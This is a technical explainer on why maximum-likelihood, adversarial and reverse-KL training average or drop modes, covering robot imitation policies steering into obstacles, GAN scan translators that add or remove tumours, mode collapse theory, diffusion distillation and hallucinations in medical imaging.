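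Suppose a medical assistant is finetuned on pharmacists' replies, many of which give doses for drugs that the pretrained model has no information about. When asked about other unfamiliar drugs, the assistant will probably give a dose of a common size. If those replies instead refer the patient to a pharmacist, the assistant will probably do so too. This reasoning predicts the distribution of answers but not the particular false dose, and it is less reliable for drugs that the model has partial information about or whose names resemble familiar ones. Which examples are unfamiliar depends on the pretrained model, so the same finetuning set should produce more invented doses in a model with less knowledge of pharmacology, which developers could test.

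## A robot policy that has seen two safe ways round an obstacle

If the answer to a question in the training data is "left" half the time and "right" half the time, a language model learns to give each answer half the time. A robot trained on the same two answers, recorded as steering angles, may steer straight ahead instead. Maximum likelihood can produce both results because steering angles can be averaged, unlike words.

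In *imitation learning*, a robot learns from recordings of people doing a task. The simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, treats the recordings as labelled data, where the input s is the robot's sensor readings and the label a is the person's action. Training fits a *policy*, which gives an action or a distribution over actions for each input. Suppose a post stands in the middle of the road. Half the demonstrators steer left (a = −1), half steer right (a = +1), and any action between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the post.

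### The average of two safe actions

For continuous actions such as steering, the usual loss is squared error. *Ratatouille* (2025), a study of robots that move among pedestrians, sets it beside the log-likelihood loss for discrete actions, and *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) uses it for steering in a driving simulator. Squared error is also a log-likelihood. If the policy's output is a Gaussian with mean f(s) and a fixed variance σ², then

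−log π(a | s) = (a − f(s))² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

The last term is constant and the factor 1/(2σ²) only rescales the loss, so the same f minimises both. Squared-error cloning therefore fits a model with a single hump of fixed width by minimising forward KL.

At the post, the expected squared error of an action f is ½(f + 1)² + ½(f − 1)² = f² + 1. The loss is lowest at f = 0, which hits the post. It is 1 there and 2 at either safe action, −1 or +1. If 70% of the demonstrators go right, the loss is lowest at 0.4, which still hits the post. Learning the variance as well would not help, since the mean stays the same, as in the two-Gaussian example.

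With absolute error, by contrast, an even split gives every action from −1 to +1 the same average error, so the loss neither favours the middle nor rules it out. If one of the two actions is more common, that action has the lowest average error.

### Keeping both sides or choosing one

A policy can represent both ways round the obstacle if it outputs a distribution that can have two peaks. It can divide the steering range into bins and predict a probability for each, with half the probability in each outer bin and none in between. It can also output a mixture of Gaussians, with one Gaussian for each side. Training a mixture by maximum likelihood can be unstable, because the density at a demonstration grows without limit as a Gaussian centred exactly on it narrows.

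Fujita, Ichiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy*, replace the likelihood with a score that stays finite. For a single joint, the score is the average distance from the model's samples to the demonstrated action, minus half the average distance between two of the model's samples, and lower is better. At the post, an even mixture of −1 and +1 scores 0.5, while always steering at 0 and always steering at +1 both score 1. They trained an eight-jointed arm on 48 demonstrations of reaching round an obstacle for a bottle, and it produced distinct paths on both sides. However, something else in the training has to keep the joints on the same path, because the loss adds up the scores of the separate joints and so is the same for a correct mixture as for one that pairs a shoulder angle from the left path with an elbow angle from the right.

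One can also keep a restricted policy and change the divergence. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes imitation as matching the learner's distribution of trajectories to the expert's. In this framework, behavioural cloning corresponds to forward KL, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which applies adversarial training to behaviour, corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Ke and colleagues argue for reverse KL.

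Ke and colleagues' smallest test has three actions. The expert picks a or b equally often and never picks c, which can be thought of as a crash. The learner must choose between always picking a, always picking b, and a mixed policy that picks a and b equally often but sometimes picks c. Forward KL is infinite for "always a", which omits b, so it favours the mixed policy however often that policy crashes. Reverse KL is infinite for the mixed policy if it ever crashes, but only 0.69 nats for "always a". The Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite for both and favours the mixed policy as long as it crashes less than half the time. An adversarial objective therefore does not guarantee that the robot picks one side. In a small grid world with an undesirable centre square, they again found that only reverse KL settled on one of the expert's routes.

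*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) makes the same safety argument, that a reverse-KL policy may lack the expert's variety but avoids situations very unlike the demonstrations. A divergence between whole trajectories also penalises the learner for reaching states the expert never visited, which a divergence averaged over the training inputs does not.

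Demonstrations are samples and don't provide a density, so Ke and colleagues have to estimate the reverse KL with a discriminator, using trajectories that the learner itself produces. The robot must therefore act, and sometimes crash, during training, or practise in a simulator. The estimate may also need exponentially many samples. On larger simulated bodies, they had to mix in some of the true reward to make training reliable. The demonstrations there had only one mode, so their evidence that reverse KL avoids averaging comes from the toy problems.

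### How smoothness limits a generator

Diffusion and flow policies can sample either side without fixing the number of modes in advance. A flow policy draws random noise u and moves it in small steps to an action, following directions given by a trained network. At the post, it could send negative noise to the action −1 and positive noise to +1. This mapping has a jump at u = 0, which neural networks can only approximate because they are continuous functions.

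Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, work out the consequences. They fix one observation and assume that the valid actions form separate sets, at least a distance Δ apart. The sampler is a deterministic map from Gaussian noise to actions, with *Lipschitz constant* L, meaning that a change in the noise can change the action by at most L times as much. If N is the number of modes that each receive a probability above τ, then

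N ≤ 1 + c(τ) · L/Δ, where c(τ) = 2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The maximum number of modes grows with L/Δ because two noise values that lead to different modes must be at least Δ/L apart. This leaves gaps between the noise regions of different modes, and noise that falls in a gap produces an action that belongs to no mode.

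The bound on N is loose. At τ = 0.01, c(τ) is about 545, so sixteen modes need an L/Δ of only 0.03. A companion result limits the probability B of landing between modes, and it is more informative:

B ≥ (N − 1) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)) · Δ / (2L)

where φ is the standard normal density. For sixteen modes with more than 1% each and no more than 1% in between, L/Δ must be at least about 20. Neither result guarantees that training will find all the modes when L is large enough.

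Datres and colleagues tested this on four navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The policy saw one image and had to produce a complete path without correcting it on the way. Regression, which outputs a single path, never succeeded on any task. The flow policy gave these results, where L is a lower estimate from pairs of noise values that led to different routes:

| Task | Safe routes | Measured L/Δ | Invalid paths |
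|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | 0% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | 0.1% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 53% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 59% |

The policy found nearly all the routes even where more than half of its paths were invalid. A diffusion policy showed the same pattern. These results fit the theory, but the four tasks cannot isolate the effect of smoothness because the sixteen-route tasks are also harder in other ways.

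### How regularisation brings the average back

Engineers often limit how sharply a network's output can change, because smoother networks train more stably. Suppose the sampler at the post outputs L times a standard normal draw, clipped to the range −1 to +1. About 0.4% of its actions hit the post when L = 100, 4% when L = 10, and 38% when L = 1. Under a tight limit, the policy can avoid the post only by giving up one side. A mode-covering objective penalizes giving up a side, so the crashes come from the objective and the smoothness limit together.

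A different regulariser has a similar effect in policies that store the choice of side in a hidden code, z. During training, an encoder takes the demonstrated action and produces z, and a decoder turns z and the scene into an action. When the policy is used, there is no demonstrated action, so it draws z from a *prior*, a distribution that does not depend on the action. Training therefore adds a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the prior. If z records which of two equally likely sides the demonstrator took, the divergence averages at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, which adds at least 0.69β to the loss. Once β is large enough, the loss is lower when z leaves out the side, and the decoder then produces a compromise between the two.

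On the two-route task, success was 97% at β = 0.01, 90% at 0.1, 17% at 0.31 and zero at 0.62 and above. On the four-route task, success fell from 94% at 0.01 to zero at 0.04. ACT, a widely used policy of this type, sets β to 10 by default, which Datres and colleagues consider likely to produce single-mode policies. The critical value depends on the scale of the action loss, so these thresholds do not apply directly to other robots.

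### Counting the failures

The clearest count of physical failures comes from the same work. A surgical robot had to grasp bowel tissue in a model abdomen, with a safe region on either side of a delicate one. The training data had 45 demonstrations for each side, and each policy was tested 20 times. The regression policy grasped the delicate region in all 20 trials. The flow policy did so once and succeeded 19 times. Another policy, which had collapsed to one side during training, grasped the delicate region twice and succeeded 17 times. Twenty trials are too few to rank the last two policies, but enough to show clearly that regression did worse than both.

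The regression policy appears to have been trained with absolute error. When demonstrations are split evenly between the two sides, every action between them has the same average error. If so, the loss did not force the policy into the middle, and the network or its optimisation must have led it there.

Such clean splits are rare in the usual benchmarks. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared regression with flow policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly those needing high precision. The team also had the robot execute the average of 64 actions sampled from the flow policies, which should fail badly if the samples lie on opposite sides of an obstacle. Success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on a block-pushing task, from 0.99 to 0.97 in a simulated kitchen and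 from 0.80 to 0.76 on a task of hanging up a tool.

Pan and colleagues also collected new demonstrations from a deterministic policy, so that each situation had only one demonstrated action. Flow still beat regression by 0.72 to 0.64, a smaller lead than the 0.78 to 0.58 on the human data. They attribute most of flow's advantage to computing the action in several supervised steps and adding noise during training. A two-step regression policy with both features matched flow.

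Datres and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by estimating the number of modes per state. They found between 1.0 and 1.2 modes in five simulation benchmarks, and 2.3 in the surgical data when they looked 30 actions ahead. Pan and colleagues suggest that datasets rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation, because observations have so many dimensions. A regression policy can then learn to go left in one scene and right in a slightly different one. But if its steering changes continuously as the post moves from one side to the other, the steering must pass through 0 at some position. The risk shrinks to a narrow band of scenes and could easily go unnoticed in an average success rate.

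Crash counts from driving are harder to interpret because different errors can lead to the same collision. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) separates averaging from two other such errors, poor fitting of individual actions and drift into states that the demonstrations do not cover. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), the learned planner of a system called UniAD hit a car in 182 simulated runs. A textbook planner with the same perception completed the route in 31 of them, which puts the fault in the learned planner but does not show that averaging was the cause.

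Sampling can also average the two directions over time. If a policy chose left (−1) or right (1) independently 20 times a second, its mean steering over one second would lie between −0.5 and 0.5 about 99% of the time. To avoid this, many policies sample a sequence of actions at once. The first swerve also helps keep the policy on one side, because it changes the view and most demonstrations from the new position continue to the same side. It is still difficult to preserve both variety and smooth motion. In *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation* (2026), ordinary flow matching kept two crossing paths but moved jerkily, while two other methods moved an arm smoothly past obstacles but failed to learn the alternative routes.

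### A blocked side and a new scene

Suppose a van now blocks the left side of the post. No demonstration included a van, and the policies act as if it were not there. The squared-error policy still hits the post. A reverse-KL policy that settled on the left hits the van every time, and sampling another action does not help because the policy never goes right. A mixture, diffusion or flow policy hits the van half the time.

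A separate collision checker changes the comparison because it can reject a sampled action and have the policy draw another, and the chance that five draws all go left is only 3%. With the reverse-KL policy, the checker can only stop the robot. Datres and colleagues similarly note that training a robot arm on only one of several solutions removes alternatives it may need when an obstacle is in the way. Choosing one side is thus a reasonable protection in familiar scenes, but it leaves the robot fewer ways to recover. If the demonstrations had included vans on the left, that scene would have had one right answer, and even a policy trained with squared error could have learned it.

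In a new scene, a diffusion policy may repeat a movement from its training data. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. They then tested it with the cup between the training positions, with the cup out of the fixed camera's view, and with pictures of a cat and a dog. Each time, it almost exactly reproduced one of the training movements. With unfamiliar images it tended to use the same one or two movements, much as a language model falls back on a default response. Because there was only one demonstration per position, the experiment does not show which way round an obstacle such a policy would go, but it suggests that the robot would perform a complete swerve from its training data whether or not the scene called for one.

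He et al. propose replacing the diffusion model with an explicit table of demonstrated movements, indexed by an image encoder. The table matched the diffusion policy's performance on relatively small datasets, and it can raise a warning when the current image is too far from every training image. The van would trigger that warning only if the encoder placed images of the road with the van far from images of the same road without it.

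## An adversarially trained scan translator that adds and removes tumours

A steering policy that minimises squared error can settle halfway between two good actions, and image models trained this way can blur images for the same reason. In a predicted video frame that Goodfellow reproduces, a turning head has nearly lost its ears because the model averaged over slightly different positions. Adversarial training avoids such blurs because a discriminator can easily distinguish them from photographs, but in medical imaging it has led to an error that is harder to see. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) describes networks trained to convert one type of brain scan into another. Some added tumours to scans of healthy brains or removed them from scans of diseased ones.

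### The two losses of a GAN

In a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, the generator G turns noise z into a sample G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample is real. D receives real and generated samples in equal numbers, and its loss is the usual one for a two-way classifier:

J_D = −½ E[log D(x)] − ½ E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real examples x and the second over noise. If p is the density of the real data and q that of the generator's samples, the loss at a given x is lowest when

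D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An optimal discriminator D gives the density ratio r = p/q as D/(1 − D). Goodfellow regards this way of estimating the ratio as the main difference between GANs and other generative models. The generator's loss contains no training examples, so the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator.

In the simplest version of the game, the generator minimises the average of log(1 − D(G(z))), which amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence when the discriminator is optimal. But the generator learns very slowly when the discriminator easily recognises its samples as fake. If D gives a sample a 1% chance of being real, the loss has a slope of only 0.01 with respect to the discriminator's raw score (the log-odds of that probability). Most GANs instead minimise −log D(G(z)), which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. Goodfellow calls this the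 *non-saturating* loss and says its motivation is practical rather than theoretical.

A scan translator takes an input scan a instead of noise, and its output f(a) has to resemble scans of the target type. The losses above don't require the output to show the same patient.

### Thirty-three translators

An MRI scanner can image the same brain with different settings, such as FLAIR and T1, that change the contrast between tissues. A network that turned FLAIR scans into T1 scans could spare patients part of the procedure. Cohen and colleagues tested this kind of translation on BRATS2013, a synthetic dataset in which each FLAIR slice has a matching T1 slice that serves as the correct output. Of 1,700 slices, half with tumours, they used 1,400 to build their training sets and kept 300 for testing, 53% of which had tumours.

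The study compared three kinds of loss. CycleGAN trains one translator in each direction, f from FLAIR to T1 and g from T1 to FLAIR. Its loss combines an adversarial term with a penalty, |g(f(a)) − a|, for differences between the original scan and its round-trip translation, so it can train without matched pairs of scans. A conditional GAN needs matched pairs because its discriminator receives the source scan together with either the real or the translated one. The L1 model has no discriminator and minimises the absolute difference between each predicted pixel and the true one.

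Cohen and colleagues trained 33 models, 11 for each loss, varying the share of tumour slices in the T1 training data from 0% to 100%. The share in the FLAIR data changed with the T1 share for the two paired methods but stayed at 50% for CycleGAN. Instead of a doctor, a small neural network with 80% accuracy on the test set classified each translated scan as showing a tumour or not.

With CycleGAN, the share of scans that the classifier labelled as containing tumours rose with the share of tumours in the T1 training data. The labels were steadier for the conditional GAN, but its pixel error changed with the training mixture. In the example images, the tumour gradually appeared and grew as tumour slices became more common in training. This happened even in some scans that the classifier labelled correctly at every mixture, so counting labels understates how much the training mixture distorts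 the scans.

The L1 model changed least. It failed clearly only when it was trained without tumours and then translated slices that contained them. When trained only on tumour slices, it could still translate healthy ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the healthy tissue around each tumour.

The classifier's errors are unlikely to have produced the trend. If it was equally accurate on both classes, it would label about 52% of perfectly translated test scans as having tumours, whatever the training mixture. The comparison between losses is less certain. Each condition had only one model, so the results do not show how much two runs of the same method would differ. CycleGAN also had a harder task than the other two methods, because only its source and target data contained different proportions of scans with tumours. The conditional GAN and the L1 model trained on the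 same pairs, and the conditional GAN, which is adversarial, produced more distortion.

### A realistic scan of the wrong patient

Reversing the direction of the divergence would not have helped CycleGAN. Suppose that half the FLAIR slices have tumours, all the T1 training slices are healthy, and we compare images only by whether they show a tumour. A faithful translator produces tumours half the time. Its forward KL from the T1 data is 0.69 nats, its Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22 nats and its reverse KL is infinite. A translator that erases every tumour scores zero on all three. Any divergence between the outputs and the T1 training data is lowest for the translator that erases the tumours, because those data are the wrong target.

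The same reasoning predicts the direction and minimum size of the error. If half the source slices and a share t of the target T1 slices contain tumours, the outputs can match the target only if the translator wrongly adds or removes tumours in at least |t − 0.5| of the slices. At t = 0.3, it must remove tumours from at least a fifth of all slices, or two fifths of those with tumours. A real translator may not match the target exactly, but a developer who knows both shares can tell before training whether to expect missing or invented tumours.

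The round-trip penalty does not rule this out, because f can encode a deleted tumour in details of the T1 image that do not look like a tumour, and g can use those details to rebuild it. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work that found CycleGAN encoding information in this way.

Equal shares would remove the pressure to change labels but would not guarantee correct ones. A translator that gave every healthy patient a tumour and every tumour patient a healthy brain would still produce tumours in half its outputs. An ordinary discriminator could not detect this swap because it receives only the translated scan, but a conditional discriminator also receives the FLAIR scan and can detect it. Cohen and colleagues suspect that how much of the conditional discriminator's capacity goes to a feature still depends on how common the feature is, though they did not test this separately.

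Pixel losses have a related weakness, because absolute error favours the more common answer, as it did with steering. If a FLAIR patch doesn't clearly show whether a lesion is present, and only 20% of similar patches in training had one, the model predicts healthy tissue. The L1 model did well here mostly because FLAIR shows the tumours. Cohen and colleagues recommend that doctors not interpret translated scans directly, but they do not object to using them as extra training data for other models.

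### Churches without people, cars or fences

CycleGAN erased tumours when its target data had none, but other GANs leave out things even when their target data contain them. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied generators trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms. They used a second network to label every pixel with one of 336 object classes, then compared the area each class covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images.

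The church generator, Progressive GAN, produced too few people, cars and fences. It made plausible scenes without them rather than smearing or misshaping them, so someone looking at its pictures one at a time would have no reason to notice.

To check individual photographs, Bau and colleagues searched for the closest image that the generator could make. Searching through the whole network was too hard, so they searched over the inputs to its later layers. Those layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot produce an object, neither can the generator. Reconstructions of real photographs left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence. The search could have missed a better match, but it recovered the generator's own images almost perfectly.

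They summarised the differences in a single number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

FSD = ||μ_g − μ_t||² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts of each object class in the generated and training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t are the covariances of those counts. On bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. All three models learned adversarially from the same photographs, so "adversarial" alone says little about how much a model will omit. Even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

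In the simple calculation for reverse KL, a model that can copy only one mode keeps the one with the most probability. But Bau and colleagues think their generators skipped what was hard to draw. For a safety test, the frequency of a category in the data is therefore an incomplete guide to whether the model will produce it.

### Does the divergence cause the collapse?

A common explanation for why GANs drop modes is that they minimise something like reverse KL, which is a fair description of the usual loss. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (Xu, Nie and Vahdat, 2025) shows that, for a large family of divergences, training moves each generated sample in the direction that increases log r, multiplied by a weight that depends on r. GAN losses have the same form when the discriminator is optimal, so we can tell from the weight which divergence each loss minimises.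 In the table, the "missing" column gives the divergence when the generator copies one of two equal modes perfectly and omits the other. The "off-support" column gives it when the generator covers both modes but puts 5% of its output outside them. The numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Generator minimises | Weight | Divergence | Missing | Off-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 − D) | r/(1 + r) | Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.02 |
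| −log D | 1/(1 + r) | softened reverse KL | 0.26 | infinite |
| −D/(1 − D) | r | forward KL | infinite | 0.05 |

Much like reverse KL, the non-saturating loss, −log D, penalises missing modes only lightly and heavily penalises outputs that never occur in the data. But Goodfellow gives two reasons to doubt that this explains mode collapse. GANs trained with the forward-KL loss in the last row still produce sharp images and cover few modes. GANs also often cover fewer modes than their capacity allows, whereas reverse KL favours as many as the model can represent. This evidence led Goodfellow to abandon his earlier view that the Jensen–Shannon divergence explained why GAN images are sharp.

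The update rule helps to explain why changing the loss did so little. Suppose the generator copies one of two well-separated modes perfectly. The ratio r is then 0.5 everywhere the generator puts samples, so its slope there is zero and the samples do not move, whatever the weight. Even a GAN trained for forward KL gets no signal in this case, because it still learns from its own samples. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) instead attributes the missing signal to reverse KL, because that divergence averages over the model's own samples.

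If the generator occasionally produces samples in the neglected mode, forward KL gives them a very large weight. If a mode holds 30% of the data but only one in a million of the generator's samples, r is 300,000. At 64 samples per step, however, such a sample appears only about once in 15,600 steps. Goodfellow and Xu et al. both note that a few samples dominate this loss and make its gradient erratic.

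Real discriminators are smooth and imperfect, so they do provide a slope between modes, but following it can make the generator cycle between them. Suppose two modes, A and B, each hold half the data and the generator produces only A. The optimal discriminator gives samples from A a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, of being real, and gives samples from B a probability of 1. If the discriminator then stayed fixed, the generator's best move would be to shift all its samples to B. Once the discriminator learned to lower its probability for B, the generator would do better by returning to A. Goodfellow shows a GAN doing this on a ring of small clusters, producing one cluster at a time and moving to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one.

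Adversarial training is meant to find the generator that does best when the discriminator can always respond to it. If the generator instead responds to a fixed discriminator, it does best by mapping all noise to the single output that the discriminator scores as most realistic. Training updates both networks together, which favours neither order, but Goodfellow suggests that in practice it often behaves like the second. The unrolled GAN addresses this by taking a few of the discriminator's future steps into account when updating the generator. In small experiments, using ten or fewer such steps noticeably reduced mode dropping. This supports the explanation because the loss stayed the same.

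Reverse KL can still cause collapse during training, as its weak gradient for a lost mode suggested in the opening section. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) analyses a mixture of Gaussians trained to match another mixture, a standard use of reverse KL without a discriminator. The model could represent the target exactly but still collapsed, either because several of its Gaussians moved to the same place or some of their weights shrank to zero. Whether it collapsed depended on the distance between the modes. In GANs, the alternating training of the generator and discriminator is another cause, and Goodfellow's forward-KL result suggests that it is often enough to cause collapse by itself.

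### Why one continuous generator cannot keep modes apart

Goodfellow's argument from capacity assumes that the generator could have represented more modes. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, question this for data that fall into separate pieces. The generator is continuous and its noise fills one connected region, so, like the robot's flow policy, it can only produce outputs that form a single connected piece. If one noise value gives a cat and another gives a bird, moving gradually between them must produce intermediate pictures.

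In the smallest example from Khayatkhoei and colleagues, the data are −2 and +2 with equal probability, and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. If the generator's output can change at most L times as fast as its noise, crossing the 4 units between the data points takes an interval of noise at least 4/L long, out of a total length of 2. So at least 2/L of the samples fall between the points, or 10% for L = 20, unless the generator stops producing one of the points. They propose this trade-off as a reason for mode dropping.

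Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, turn the trade-off into a theorem for Gaussian noise of any dimension. If two equally common modes are a distance D apart and the generator covers both equally, its precision α, the share of samples that land on a mode, satisfies

α + (D/L) · φ(Φ⁻¹(α/2)) ≤ 1

As in Datres and colleagues' bound for robot policies, φ and Φ describe the standard normal distribution, and the limit comes from the gap in the noise between the two modes. The proof shows that the gap's probability is at least the second term, however the noise regions are arranged. For 99% precision, L must be about 40 times D.

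More modes create more boundaries, which lowers the limit on precision. With D/L = 0.2, the limit is about 92% for two modes and, under some assumptions about how the modes divide up the noise, about 81% for a thousand. Tanielian and colleagues expect the true limit for many modes to be lower still, since nobody knows which division minimises the boundaries.

Real modes usually have soft edges, and there an exact fit is possible but needs a steep function. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that to reproduce two Gaussians with standard deviation σ, means a distance d apart and weights λ and 1 − λ, a generator needs

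L ≥ σ · exp[d²/(8σ²) − Φ⁻¹(λ)²/2]

L must be at least 78 for the 70:30 pair of clusters in the opening section, and at least 268,000 for equal clusters ten standard deviations apart. Many GANs deliberately limit L to keep training stable, which can reduce the variety of their outputs.

The loss then determines how a generator responds to this limit. In the table above, when covering both modes means putting 5% of the output between them, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon are lower for covering both, while the non-saturating loss is lower for dropping one. Goodfellow's second objection is weaker here than it looks, because "as many modes as the model can represent" may be only one if the model must avoid the space between them. The first objection still stands, because GANs trained to minimise forward KL should cover both modes even if some samples fall between them.

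Several designs avoid the constraint. Khayatkhoei and colleagues train a set of separate generators and learn how often to use each. Tanielian and colleagues keep a single generator but discard samples where its output changes very fast with the noise. These samples tend to lie between modes. Diffusion models build up a steep function from many gentle steps. Fifty steps that each stretch distances by 10% multiply them by 117 in total, more than the factor of 78 in the example. Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models fitted separated modes while their networks stayed fairly smooth.

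The continuity argument applies less well to brain scans, because a tumour can shrink gradually to nothing. Every image on a path from a diseased brain to a healthy one can therefore look realistic, even though some may show a small tumour that could lead to a false diagnosis.

### Distilling slow image generators into fast ones

GANs no longer dominate image generation, but adversarial and reverse-KL losses are still commonly used to speed up diffusion models. A diffusion model may run its network dozens of times to make one picture. *Distillation* uses this slow model as a teacher to train a student that needs only one to eight runs. *Distribution matching distillation* (DMD) trains the student to produce pictures with the same distribution as the teacher's, but not necessarily the same picture for each noise value.

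The method uses the *score*, the direction in which log density rises fastest. The student makes an image, and the training procedure adds noise to it. The teacher estimates the score of the noised real distribution at that point, while another network, trained continually on the student's images, estimates the score of the student's distribution. The difference between the two scores is the slope of log r. Moving the student's output along this slope with a constant weight reduces KL(student || teacher), the reverse KL. The added noise makes separate modes overlap, which restores some of the missing slope between them.

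The original version also trained the student to match the teacher's picture for each noise value. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024) estimates that making these pictures for SDXL, a large model, would take about 700 days on an A100 processor, and notes that the extra term conflicts with matching distributions. This second version of the method, DMD2, added a GAN loss, as Zhang and colleagues note. Researchers have since extended the approach to language (*Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) and to video made a piece at a time (*DistillAlign*, 2026).

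Distilled student models produce less varied outputs. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made ten images for each of 100 prompts and scored variety as one minus the average similarity of the images' features. The image model SD3-Medium scored 0.269, and a four-step student scored 0.214. Zhang and colleagues describe weak camera motion, very slow action and broken layouts in four-step video models.

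These losses need not mean that whole modes are missing. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) distinguishes dropping modes from losing variety within them, which happens when many noise values produce nearly the same picture. An average similarity score cannot show which of the two has happened.

Most papers on DMD blame reverse KL, and experiments with other divergences partly support this. Xu and colleagues replaced the constant weight with the weights for forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and other divergences. The less mode-seeking divergences consistently beat earlier reverse-KL methods on image quality scores, but none was best in every setting. On the small images of CIFAR-10, divergences that cover more modes generally did best. On the larger and harder ImageNet-64 and in text-to-image generation, a steady gradient mattered more than covering modes,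 and Jensen–Shannon did better than forward KL. *sDMD* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept reverse KL and added a term from optimal transport, which measures how far samples would have to move to match the target. This increased variety compared with DMD2 on models including FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image-20B.

In text-to-image models, however, the training signal is usually not the reverse-KL gradient alone. It also contains *classifier-free guidance*, a technique that exaggerates the difference a prompt makes to the model's prediction. *Decoupled DMD* (2025), from Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, splits the update into two parts:

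(teacher's score − student's score) + (α − 1) · (teacher's score with the prompt − teacher's score without it)

The first part is the reverse-KL gradient. The second is the guidance part, which has a factor of 6 when the guidance strength α is 7. Training on the guidance part alone quickly turned a slow model into a fast one, but the images became oversaturated and training eventually collapsed. Training on the reverse-KL part alone was stable but produced much worse images. A simple penalty on the mean and variance of the pixels could also prevent the collapse, but it reduced image quality somewhat. A GAN loss worked too, until training broke down after 4,000 steps. The paper concludes that guidance is mainly responsible for making the model fast and that distribution matching keeps training stable.

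Guidance by itself reduces variety, suppressing weaker modes early in generation and shrinking the variation within each mode later (*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, 2025). Guidance can't fully explain Tang and colleagues' result, because their teacher used strong guidance when it scored 0.269. But a student trained on guided scores may have a narrower target than the distribution its teacher samples from, in which case part of the loss of variety comes from the target.

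Tang and colleagues also located the loss of variety within the sampling process. They used the teacher for the part of sampling that the student covers in its first step, then used the unchanged student for the rest. Variety rose from 0.214 to 0.312, above the teacher's score, and increased for 98 of the 100 prompts. The student's last three steps could therefore still produce varied images from suitable starting points. Adding 72,192 parameters, active only in the first step, raised the student's score to 0.294 without using the teacher at run time. Two scores that predict human preference fell by 0.7% and 1.5%.

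This result fits better with a first step that maps different noise to similar places, which the continuity argument predicts when a few large steps replace many small ones. It does not fit the idea that reverse KL has permanently deleted the missing images from the student. Reverse KL and guidance may both contribute to this mapping, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Someone testing a distilled model for harmful images learns less from ten samples of one prompt than they would from ten of its teacher's, because the student's samples resemble each other more.

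### Invented structures in recent medical imaging

The danger that Cohen and colleagues described remains, although newer methods have replaced the ones they tested. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration define a hallucination as a plausible error that may or may not matter for the patient. They list distribution-matching losses among its causes, along with poor encodings and networks that process too small a part of the image at once. They also warn that one must expect hallucinations when translating scans of patients whose disease is absent from the training data, as happened with the L1 model.

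Older reconstruction methods leave streaks or blurs that radiologists recognise. Granstedt and colleagues show a CT image, sharpened by AI from low-resolution data, that contains two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features the patient does not have. These false features look normal, and a reader can identify them only by comparing the image with a full-quality scan. The paper also cites a 2024 report in which deep-learning reconstruction inserted false cartilage damage into MRI scans of joints. None of the remedies the paper reviews prevents hallucinations entirely.

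The problem is also difficult to measure. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, found that three standard image-quality measures gave higher scores to some scans with false structures than to correct but slightly blurred ones. The false structures came from diffusion models, so dropping the adversarial loss does not remove the fault. When two experts marked hallucinated regions in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

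To get reliable labels, Kim and colleagues inserted hallucinations themselves, building a set of 4,350 brain images from 1,450 MRI slices in which the location of every inserted error is known. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. A new measure that focuses on small regions detected the errors much better than standard measures did.

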